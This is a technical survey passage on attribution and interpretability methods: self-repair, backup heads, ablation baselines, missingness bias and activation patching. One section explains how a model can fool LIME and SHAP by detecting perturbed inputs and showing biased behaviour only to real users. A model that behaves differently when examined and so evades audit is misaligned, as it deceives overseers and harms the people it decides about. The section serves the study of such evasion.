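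Testing a component both by removing it from the full set and by adding it to an empty one can still miss its contribution. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Removing one input from all three leaves the output at 1, and adding one to none leaves it at 0. Each input therefore scores zero in both tests, though its Shapley value is 1/3.

### Attention that repairs itself

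Edin and colleagues found an OR relation inside the softmax of attention heads, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the first token's attention score shifts its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both scores are removed, because all the weight then goes to the third token.

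The gradient misses the effect for the same reason. In the earlier formula for the gradient of an attention score $e_j$, the weight $A_j$ affects the output at the rate $h_j$. Raising $e_j$ raises $A_j$ at the rate $A_j(1 - A_j)$ and lowers every other weight $A_k$ at the rate $A_j A_k$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} = h_j A_j (1 - A_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} h_k A_k A_j = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k (h_j - h_k),$$

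where the last step uses the fact that the weights sum to one, so $1 - A_j = \sum_{k \neq j} A_k$. In the example, $h$ is $(1, 1, 0)$ if $f$ is the head's output. The first token's gradient is $0.5 \times [0.5\,(1 - 1) + 0\,(1 - 0)] = 0$, even though $h_1$ is 1.

Real attention weights are never exactly zero. Edin and colleagues prove that if all tokens with a weight above $\epsilon$ have the same $h$, then the gradient for any of them is at most

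$$\epsilon\, A_j \sum_{k:\, A_k \le \epsilon} |h_j - h_k|.$$

With attention weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, for example, the gradient is about 0.005. This small gradient hides the components that feed the head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends. Components that act through the values are unaffected.

This fault differs from saturated attention, since a weight of 0.5 is far from either extreme. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as AtP\* does, would not help. If a patch to the first token's key moves all its weight to the second token, the weights change by −0.5 and 0.5, and the estimated effect is $-0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0$, which is correct for a single patch.

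To see how often this happens, Edin and colleagues took the attention patterns that contained the most influential weights and counted those in which at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of $h$. Every input had such cases, between 65 and 1,200 on average depending on the model and dataset. In them, removing the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The selection rule makes that gap likely, so the counts are more informative, although they depend on the chosen thresholds.

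### GIM and what each of its changes adds

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), keeps the ordinary forward pass and changes the backward pass in three ways:

- **Softmax temperature.** It divides the attention scores by 2 before computing the softmax's derivatives. This flattens the weights, so tokens with different values of $h$ count for more. In the example with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the formula gives 0.031 with the flatter weights instead of 0.005.
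- **Frozen normalisation.** It treats the standard deviation in each layer normalisation as a constant. Otherwise the gradient includes the way normalisation amplifies the remaining components when one shrinks.
- **Halved products.** It divides the gradient by two wherever the network multiplies two activations, the correction for double counting in the query–key example.

Edin and colleagues report circuit scores from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where GIM scored best in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task. The exception was the recipient task in GPT-2, where exact patching of every connection scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24. On this measure, a circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the full model's margin between the right and wrong answers. GIM's circuits average 2.13, so they exaggerate this margin, because they leave out components that work against the right answer.

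On the benchmark's other measure, distance from 1 (lower is better), GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07 and plain EAP scored 0.08. Edin and colleagues object that this measure ranks components by the absolute size of their scores, and so penalises a method for correctly identifying harmful ones. The objection is reasonable, but the tie suggests that GIM's advantage is more in distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones than in reproducing what the model does.

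GIM was also tested on scoring input tokens, with seven language models and six datasets. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the output, as a fraction of its original value, as the highest-scoring tokens are removed. Sufficiency is the same quantity when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first, so lower is better. GIM beat gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in nearly all cases. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that is the source of GIM's halving rule, came close to GIM and sometimes beat it.

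Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time on five of the models to find out what each contributes. The table averages their results over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| GIM without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GIM without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
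| GIM without halved products | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The softmax change, the only one aimed at attention self-repair, adds very little. About 40 per cent of its improvement in sufficiency comes from a single combination of model and dataset (Qwen 3B on a hate-speech dataset). Attention self-repair may be widespread but have little influence on which tokens rank highest. The change could matter more for circuits, but Edin and colleagues ran this comparison only on input tokens, to save computation.

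Zhang and Wang argue that their objection to local corrections also applies to GIM. On the recipient task in GPT-2, GIM raised the error for the five most important heads from 18 to 55 per cent, although their test uses isolated patches, which penalises any method that credits redundant heads. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error for heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent, so the result also depends on which heads are measured.

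Calling GIM "local" is also slightly unfair, since it modifies every softmax, normalisation and product between the output and the component. But each rule still deals with a single operation. The function $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, built from a ReLU, contains none of these operations, so GIM leaves its gradient at zero when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. GIM also makes no correction when two heads in different layers back each other up through an ordinary feed-forward network.

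### Backup heads and other sources of self-repair

Attention self-repair happens within one head, but one part of a network can also compensate for another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of language models and found that another layer made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

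The best-documented case of redundancy is the recipient task in GPT-2, where three attention heads copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads take over, and their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

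A backup that does nothing until it is needed is harder to find than a second active copy. Suppose head $A$ outputs 1, head $B$ outputs $\max(0,\, 1 - A)$, and the network adds them. In the intact network $B$ outputs 0, which is also its baseline. Any score that multiplies by the change in $B$'s activation from baseline is therefore zero for $B$. This includes Integrated Gradients, although it gave credit to both inputs of the OR function. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same single-ablation effect.

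Their solution is to measure each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a known set of components $S$:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_u).$$

Here $z_M$ denotes the logits after removing the components in $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the model's output probabilities. In the toy network, the effect of removing head $B$ grows from 0 to 1.

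In GPT-2, with the three name-copying heads as $S$, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67 per cent. When Gong and colleagues removed three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell from 94 to 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

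Much self-repair happens without backup components. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary text and compared each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the actual change. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, though it was usually incomplete. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

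Part of it comes from the final layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector that the normalisation divides by its own size, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are now the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE},$$

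where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio of 1.02. The change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide because the fractions are so noisy.

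Another source of self-repair is the loss of an opposing signal. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in GPT-2's recipient task to two heads that normally push down the logits of names the model is already predicting. When the name-copying heads are removed, these two heads attend less to the name and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it.

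A low ablation score means different things under these mechanisms. If a backup head compensates, the network has another way to do the task, whereas normalisation compensates only because the ablation changed the scale of a vector, which Rushing and Nanda describe as a side effect of unrelated mathematics.

### Ye's ablations of small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested how well gradients predict ablation effects in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. The models were trained on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested on longer ones. For each of a model's 20 components (16 attention heads and four feed-forward networks), Ye compared the size of the gradient for its weights with the accuracy lost when its output was replaced by its average. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it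 was −0.18.

Ye attributes the low correlation for sorting to redundancy. Some components ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, which Ye describes as 14 times the damage predicted from individual ablations.

The factor of 14 is the joint loss, 43.8 points, divided by the mean single loss, 3.1 points. If the components did not interact, the joint loss would equal the sum of the single losses. Ye counts 35 such attention heads across the ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model. If the joint ablation removed all of them, the single losses would sum to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum. The models also differed widely. In one, the mean single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, which is less than two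 average single losses combined.

Some of the remaining gap may come from Ye's accuracy measure, which counts a list as correct only if every number is in the right place. Removing one component might reduce the right number's logit margin at each position without changing the output, while removing several might change the output at many positions at once. That would look like redundancy even if the components' effects on the logits were additive.

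It is also unclear how far the results apply to circuit research. The models have only four layers, and Ye leaves pre-trained language models to future work. The size of a weight gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights, whereas attribution patching multiplies the derivative with respect to an activation by a specific change in that activation. The low correlation therefore doesn't measure attribution patching's accuracy. It also doesn't show that the gradients were wrong. The components they ranked highly did matter as a group, so the single ablations may be the worse guide in this experiment.

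### What joint measurement costs

The sure way to find redundancy is to remove components in combination, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Testing them one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt, testing pairs takes 10,296 more, and testing triples takes another 487,344. There are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets in total. Stopping at pairs is risky because a function such as $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ still outputs 1 after any two inputs are removed.

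Analysts can reduce the computation in several ways, each with a drawback. Estimating Shapley values from random orderings takes about 144 runs per ordering, and the estimates remain noisy unless there are many orderings. Gong and colleagues' method needs 284 runs, two for each of the other 141 heads and two shared ones. It captures interactions of every order between a candidate and the removed set, but the analyst must already know which set to remove. Second derivatives could estimate the interaction between each pair, although Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of components. These derivatives are also all zero where the function is flat, as $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ is at $(1, 1)$.

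A single number for each pair can also hide how the two interact. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) shows that signed scores mix redundancy with synergy, the paper's term for the AND-like case. The interaction is −1 for OR, where either input is enough, and +1 for AND, where both are needed. If two heads act like OR on half of the prompts and like AND on the rest, their average interaction is zero, the same as for two unrelated heads.

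### What an equal split can mean

Giving each of two redundant inputs a score of 0.5 is a convention for sharing credit. The score doesn't match the effect of any removal, since removing one input lowers the output by 0 and removing both lowers it by 1. It also doesn't show that the inputs are redundant, because the inputs to an AND function or a plain average get the same scores. An analyst also needs to measure the effect of removing each input alone to distinguish these three cases.

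Each redundant input's Shapley value shrinks as the number of copies grows. With 100 redundant inputs, each has a Shapley value of 0.01, and an analyst who discards everything below 0.05 would discard the whole group. The sum of the group's values is more dependable, because it equals the effect of removing the whole group if the group doesn't interact with anything else.

Methods can also divide credit differently between the same inputs. At $(3, 1)$, either input alone is still enough to keep $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ at 1, and the Shapley values are still 0.5 each. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give 0.75 and 0.25 because they divide the credit in proportion to the inputs' sizes. Neither division is more correct, since the function is symmetric in the two inputs and only their values differ.

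An equal split credits a dormant backup for what it could do rather than what it did. In the toy network, $A$ and $B$ both have Shapley values of 0.5 under ablation, though $B$ contributed nothing to this output. This split is useful to someone who wants to disable a behaviour and needs to know everything that could produce it, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network arrived at this answer. Edin and colleagues likewise say that the choice between joint and individual effects depends on the causal question. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a fully repaired component has a single "true effect".

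## Choice of baseline and perturbation

In the toy functions above, removing an input meant setting it to zero. But no pixel value in a photograph means "nothing here", and most neurons have no neutral activation, so an analyst of a real network has to choose a replacement. Different baselines make different comparisons, so two lists of scores can disagree and both be correct. A replacement can also create an off-distribution input, one unlike any in the training data, and the output may then change because the input is strange rather than because information is missing.

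### A linear function with two baselines

For $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 3)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives attribution scores of 2 and 3, so $x_2$ ranks higher. Changing the baseline to $(0, 2)$ gives scores of 2 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks higher. Occlusion, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give these scores, because on a linear function each returns the weight times the feature's difference from its baseline.

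Both lists are complete, since the output is 5 above its value at the first baseline and 3 above that at $(0, 2)$. The four methods can therefore agree even when the baseline is unsuitable.

Suppose $x_2$ is a job applicant's years of experience, and the applicant has three. The attribution measures how much those three years add compared with none if the baseline is 0, or compared with a typical applicant's two if the baseline is 2. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, demonstrate this with a network trained on simulated data, where the target includes a feature $X_2$ with a coefficient of 1 and an average of 2. The feature's contribution averages about 2 against a baseline of zero, but about 0 against a baseline of average values.

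Koenen and Wright argue that attribution methods give different results more because of such differences in what they measure than because of differences in quality. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, methods often ranked the features differently for the same person. Yet for most methods that do more than take the plain gradient, the scores that different methods gave a feature correlated highly across people. Both can happen in a linear model, where changing the baseline adds the same constant to a feature's score for every person. This can reorder the features within one explanation, but it doesn't change the differences between people's scores for that feature.

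A feature that equals its baseline always scores zero under these four methods, because replacing it changes nothing. Suppose a model detects dark objects with $f(x) = 1 - x$, where $x$ is the brightness of a pixel. A black pixel has $x = 0$ and an output of 1, but its score is 0 with a black baseline and 1 with a white one. With a black baseline, the blackest fur in a photograph of a black cat gets no credit, even if the classifier relies on it. A baseline of average brightness causes the same problem for pixels of average brightness.

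### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built a test around the arbitrary meaning of zero. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a copy for images with values from −1 to 0, and adjusted the biases in its first layer to cancel the shift $m$:

$$x^{\text{shifted}} = x + m, \qquad b^{\text{shifted}} = b - w^\top m.$$

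The two networks have the same weights and give the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should therefore give the same scores for both, a requirement they call input invariance. They also tried a shift that adds a checkered pattern instead of one constant.

| Method | Scores after a uniform shift | Scores after a checkered shift |
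|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Same | Same |
| Gradient × input | Different | Different |
| LRP with its implicit zero baseline | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the lowest pixel value | Same | Different |
| PatternAttribution, a propagation method with a reference point derived from the data | Same | Same |

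For a one-pixel network $f(x) = 2x$, gradient × input gives a white pixel ($x = 1$) a score of 2 and a black pixel ($x = 0$) a score of 0. The shifted network computes $2x + 2$, and the same two pixels now have values of 0 and −1, so their scores are 0 and −2. In an image of a digit, the nonzero scores therefore move from the white strokes to the black background.

An adversary can also choose the shift so that gradient × input produces a target map $\hat{s}$ for one image, by solving $(x_i + m_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i = \hat{s}_i$ for the shift $m_i$ at every pixel with a non-zero gradient. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target.

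The test is less damaging to Integrated Gradients than the table suggests. If the analyst shifts the baseline with the data, from $x'$ to $x' + m$, the scores stay the same under any shift, including the checkered one, because the differences $x_i - x_i'$ and the gradients along the path don't change. Integrated Gradients fails only when the analyst keeps the old baseline after the encoding changes. Gradient × input and LRP-ε have no explicit baseline to shift, so the analyst can't correct them this way.

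### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, and the model computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + 10\max(0,\, |x_1 - x_2| - 1).$$

On realistic inputs the last term is zero, so the output is $x_1$, which is 2 at $(2, 2)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the input to $(0, 2)$ and the output to 10, so occlusion gives $x_1$ a score of −8. The drop in $x_1$ lowered the output by 2, and the resulting mismatch between the two features raised it by 10. An analyst who sees only this score would conclude that $x_1$ strongly lowers the output.

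In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found this kind of error in image classifiers and named it missingness bias. They blacked out square patches of photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With a random half of each image missing, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble a grid of black squares. With a quarter missing, the predictions were already largely unrelated to the original images. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, so the loss of important content can't be the main cause of the changes.

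The bias carries over to LIME, which relies on such masks. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours for the missing patches and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the agreement was almost as low as between random explanations. A user may change the baseline to ask a different question, as with years of experience, but few would want to compare part of an image with one particular colour.

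Integrated Gradients uses no masks, but it takes gradients at blends of the input and the baseline, and these can also be off-distribution. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1 in the data, and

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 12\,x_1(1 - x_1)\,x_2.$$

The last term is zero on every possible input, so the model just adds its features. Occlusion and Shapley values give each feature a score of 1 at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. Along the straight path, where both features equal $\alpha$, the scores from Integrated Gradients are

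$$s_1 = \int_0^1 \big[1 + 12\alpha(1 - 2\alpha)\big]\,d\alpha = -1, \qquad s_2 = \int_0^1 \big[1 + 12\alpha(1 - \alpha)\big]\,d\alpha = 3.$$

The score for $x_1$ has the wrong sign because of how the model behaves at values such as 0.5. Checking completeness would not reveal the error, since the scores still sum to 2.

### Missingness bias in medical models

Masking can push a medical classifier towards the wrong diagnosis. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as showing a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy" although the tumour is still visible. The same shift occurs across many scans, even when they avoid masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

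They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs $x'$ and on clean inputs $x$:

$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\text{class}(f(x'))\big] \,\Big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{class}(f(x))\big]\Big).$$

Here $\text{class}(\cdot)$ is a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, so its average gives the class frequencies. If a classifier labels 50 per cent of clean scans and 80 per cent of masked scans as healthy, the bias is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19$.

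Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its logits $z$ with a linear layer, $R(z) = Wz + b$. They train $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's original prediction on the clean input. The training problem is convex, so any minimum is global. For a task with four classes, the layer has only 20 parameters. Because the bias from masking grows with the share of features missing, they fit a separate layer for each of several masking levels.

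The table gives the bias on brain scans, chest X-rays and MedQA, a set of written medical questions. Lower is better.

| Remedy | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Mean colour for images, deleted words for text | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.150 |
| Retraining on masked inputs | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.170 |
| Attention that skips missing parts | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.027 |
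| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0009 |

MCal had the lowest bias on two of these datasets, but retraining had lower bias on brain scans. LIME and SHAP also ranked patches better on the calibrated brain-scan model, where the top-ranked patches alone preserved more of the model's confidence. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the output and doesn't require compute-intensive changes to the model.

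The comparison with retraining favours MCal, however, because MCal had a separate layer for each masking level, while a single retrained model had to handle them all. With only one layer for all levels, MCal typically did worse than retraining. The measured bias can also be zero when every prediction is wrong. If half of the scans were healthy and a classifier swapped "tumour" and "healthy" on every masked scan, the class frequencies would still match. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that calibration maintained or improved accuracy at all masking levels.

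Using separate layers for each masking level also complicates attribution, because two masks that differ by one patch may fall in different levels, and the measured effect of that patch would then include the switch between layers. More generally, the scores are for the calibrated model, and they apply to the original only to the extent that the correction removes the reaction to masks and changes nothing else.

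### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

With Shapley values, one way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to fill in the missing features with values that fit the ones still present. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two definitions of the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

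The marginal version draws the absent features $X_{\bar S}$ from the data without regard to the present features, while the conditional version draws only values that could occur together with the present features.

Let $f(x) = x_1$, and suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and have an average of zero. The table gives the value of each set of features and the resulting scores for the input $(2, 2)$.

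| Version | Neither present | Only $x_1$ | Only $x_2$ | Both | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal scores show which features the model uses, but computing them requires running the model on inputs that never occur, where the two features differ. The conditional scores avoid such inputs, but they give half of the credit to $x_2$, which the model ignores, because knowing $x_2$ is enough to predict the output. This violates the axiom that a feature should score zero if the function doesn't depend on it. If a loan model used income but not postcode, conditional scores could make it look as though it used postcode.

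Conditional averages are also hard to estimate when there are many features, since few or no examples match the observed values exactly. Sarpong and Commey write that the two versions agree only if all features are independent. This is slightly too strong, because the two versions also agree for $f(x) = x_1$ if $x_2$ and $x_3$ depend on each other but not on $x_1$.

### How a model can deceive LIME and SHAP

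Someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit unrealistic inputs. Slack and colleagues showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Their construction combines a biased model $b$, which uses a sensitive attribute such as race, with a harmless model $h$, which doesn't. A detector, trained to tell real inputs from perturbed ones, decides which of the two models answers:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real,} \\ h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks perturbed.} \end{cases}$$

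Real people always receive the biased decision, but LIME and SHAP mostly collect outputs from the harmless model.

Suppose a model uses a detector to send real applicants to a function $b$ and perturbed inputs to a function $h$. Every feature is 0 or 1 for real applicants, and the analyst replaces absent features with their average of 0.5, so the detector can identify perturbed inputs by checking for a value of 0.5. Let $b$ output the sensitive attribute $r$, and let $h$ output a harmless feature $u$. For an applicant with $r = u = 1$, the Shapley value is 0 for $r$ and 0.5 for $u$, even though $r$ alone determined the decision.

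The deception is less complete when the two models disagree. If the detector recognises every perturbed input, then the biased model affects only the one set in which all $d$ features are present, and Shapley values divide its effect equally:

$$s_i = s_i^{h} + \frac{b(x) - h(x)}{d},$$

where $s_i^h$ is the Shapley value for the harmless model. For an applicant with $r = 1$ and $u = 0$, the difference between the models is 1. With only two features, $r$ would receive a score of 0.5, which reveals the bias. With 20 features it would receive 0.05, the same as 18 features that neither model uses. In LIME's regression, the unmasked input is likewise only one sample among many.

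Conditional Shapley values would expose this model because they use only realistic inputs, for which the biased model always produces the output. If $r$ and $u$ are independent, $r$ receives all the attribution. But if an analyst estimates the conditional distribution badly, some inputs will again be unrealistic in ways that a detector could recognise.

### Replacing a component's activation

An analyst who removes a component must choose a value to replace it, just as when removing a pixel. Zero is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral activation. The common alternatives are the component's average activation and its activation on another, randomly drawn prompt, which is called resampling.

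Consider a component whose activation $a$ is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the rest, in a network that computes $(a - 2)^2$. The output is 1 in both cases, so computing it doesn't require information about which value $a$ had.

| Replacement | Activation | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 4 | +3 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Resampled | 1 or 3 | 1 | 0 |

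Replacing a component's output with zero or with its average makes the component look important because neither value ever occurs. Researchers usually consider the average less disruptive. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later layers off-distribution, because they all read from the same vector. In its experiments, circuits needed more components to perform well when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their averages.

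Resampling uses realistic values, but it can still mislead the network. If one head comes from a prompt about Mary while the others still process a prompt about John, the network receives contradictory information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the original prompt. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage on average:

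$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x \text{ with activation } a),\, f(x)\big).$$

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, $a^*$, because its expected loss is an average over the constants it might use. In practice, Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the average activation.

They tested this on the recipient task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 33 per cent as much as the average and 18 per cent as much as resampling. If all the extra damage is spoofing, as they argue, then most of the damage the usual methods measure does not come from lost information. Resampling did worse than the average by this standard, even though its values are individually realistic.

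The best constant also has disadvantages. The analyst has to train it for each component or circuit, and it may partly compensate for the loss of the component instead of only removing information. It also hides anything the component contributes equally to every prompt. If a head always outputs 5 and the answer depends on that 5, the best constant is 5 and the measured damage is zero. That result is right if the analyst wants to know what information the head carries about a particular prompt, but wrong if they want to know whether the model could do without the head.

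Patching from another prompt has the same property. If a component with activation $a$ affects the output by $\beta a$, patching changes the output by $\beta(a^{\text{source}} - a)$ and zeroing changes it by $-\beta a$. For the head that always outputs 5, patching therefore has no effect, while zeroing changes the output by $-5\beta$. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally, for its own model of how components add up to a decision, that neither effect limits the size of the other without further assumptions.

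### The contrasting prompt

Activation patching measures only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the prompts are "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", a component that detects a question about a landmark's location has the same activation on both and scores zero. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the contrasting prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments on multiple-choice questions therefore use two kinds of contrast, one that changes the letter of the correct answer and one that changes its content.

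Some researchers corrupt a prompt with random noise instead of a different name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the two approaches. The noise was added to the vectors that represent the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of feed-forward networks around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than the one produced by replacing names, which was hardly visible. Noise would therefore lead an analyst to conclude that the model recalls facts mainly in those layers, but replacing names would give much weaker evidence for this.

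The two approaches also identified different attention heads in the recipient task on GPT-2 small. When the output measure was the probability of the right name, replacing a name found one of the three main name-copying heads but neither of the two heads that detect repeated names. Adding noise found one of the repeated-name heads but none of the main name-copying heads. Both approaches missed important heads, so neither identified the complete circuit.

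Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution. Their evidence is a head in the first layer that normally helps with the task by attending from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. Under noise, this attention largely disappeared, and patching made the head look harmful. They recommend replacing names, but describe their evidence as tentative and don't claim that the results from noise are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

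Even with a natural contrasting prompt, the patched run may have an unnatural internal state, because it combines activations from two prompts. Using a contrasting prompt also limits the analyst to tasks that have a close contrast. Li and Janson note that the prompts usually have to match word for word at nearly every position, which is hard to arrange for more general behaviour.

### Patch size and other settings

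Even with the replacement value fixed, the analyst must choose how much to replace at a time. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (*SAM*, 2020) tested this by sliding a square patch over a 224-pixel-wide picture of a tennis ball on a black background and varying the patch's width from 5 to 53 pixels.

When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map because they covered at most about 15 per cent of the ball, too little to lower the prediction noticeably. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. This happens because a patch of width $p$ touches an object of width $w$ at $w + p - 1$ horizontal positions, so a 53-pixel patch can mark a region 71 pixels wide for a 19-pixel ball. No single patch size suits both pictures, and an analyst doesn't usually know the size of the relevant object in advance.

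Bansal and colleagues also measured the effect of other settings on 1,735 photographs. Changing the patch width by one pixel hardly altered the maps, but the error in locating the object varied by about 10 per cent of its average. For LIME, changing the number of image regions caused 130 times as much variation in one measure of accuracy as changing the random seed, which determines the masks. Much of that ratio may come from averaging over photographs before measuring the variation. Averaging over 1,735 images shrinks the random differences between seeds by a factor of about 42 if they are independent, while a change in the number of regions can shift many images in the same direction. Relative to the number of regions, the seed may therefore matter much more for a single explanation than for the average.

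### What the remedies give up

Averaging the scores over several baselines reduces the influence of any one of them, but can produce a ranking that none of them gives. In the linear example, the scores are $(2, 3)$ for one baseline and $(2, 1)$ for the other, so their average, $(2, 2)$, is a tie. Reporting both lists shows that the ranking reverses. Averaging also doesn't make the perturbed inputs more realistic, since each baseline still requires its own masks or blends.

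A generative model can fill a gap with plausible content, which keeps the altered input closer to the classifier's training data. But it may reconstruct what the analyst meant to remove. If it redraws a dog's missing ear from the rest of the dog, the prediction stays the same and the ear scores near zero, even if the classifier relies on ears. The scores also depend on the quality of the generative model. Simpler replacements are unreliable too. In the medical tests by Sridhar and colleagues, filling with the mean colour reduced the bias on chest X-rays but increased it on brain scans.

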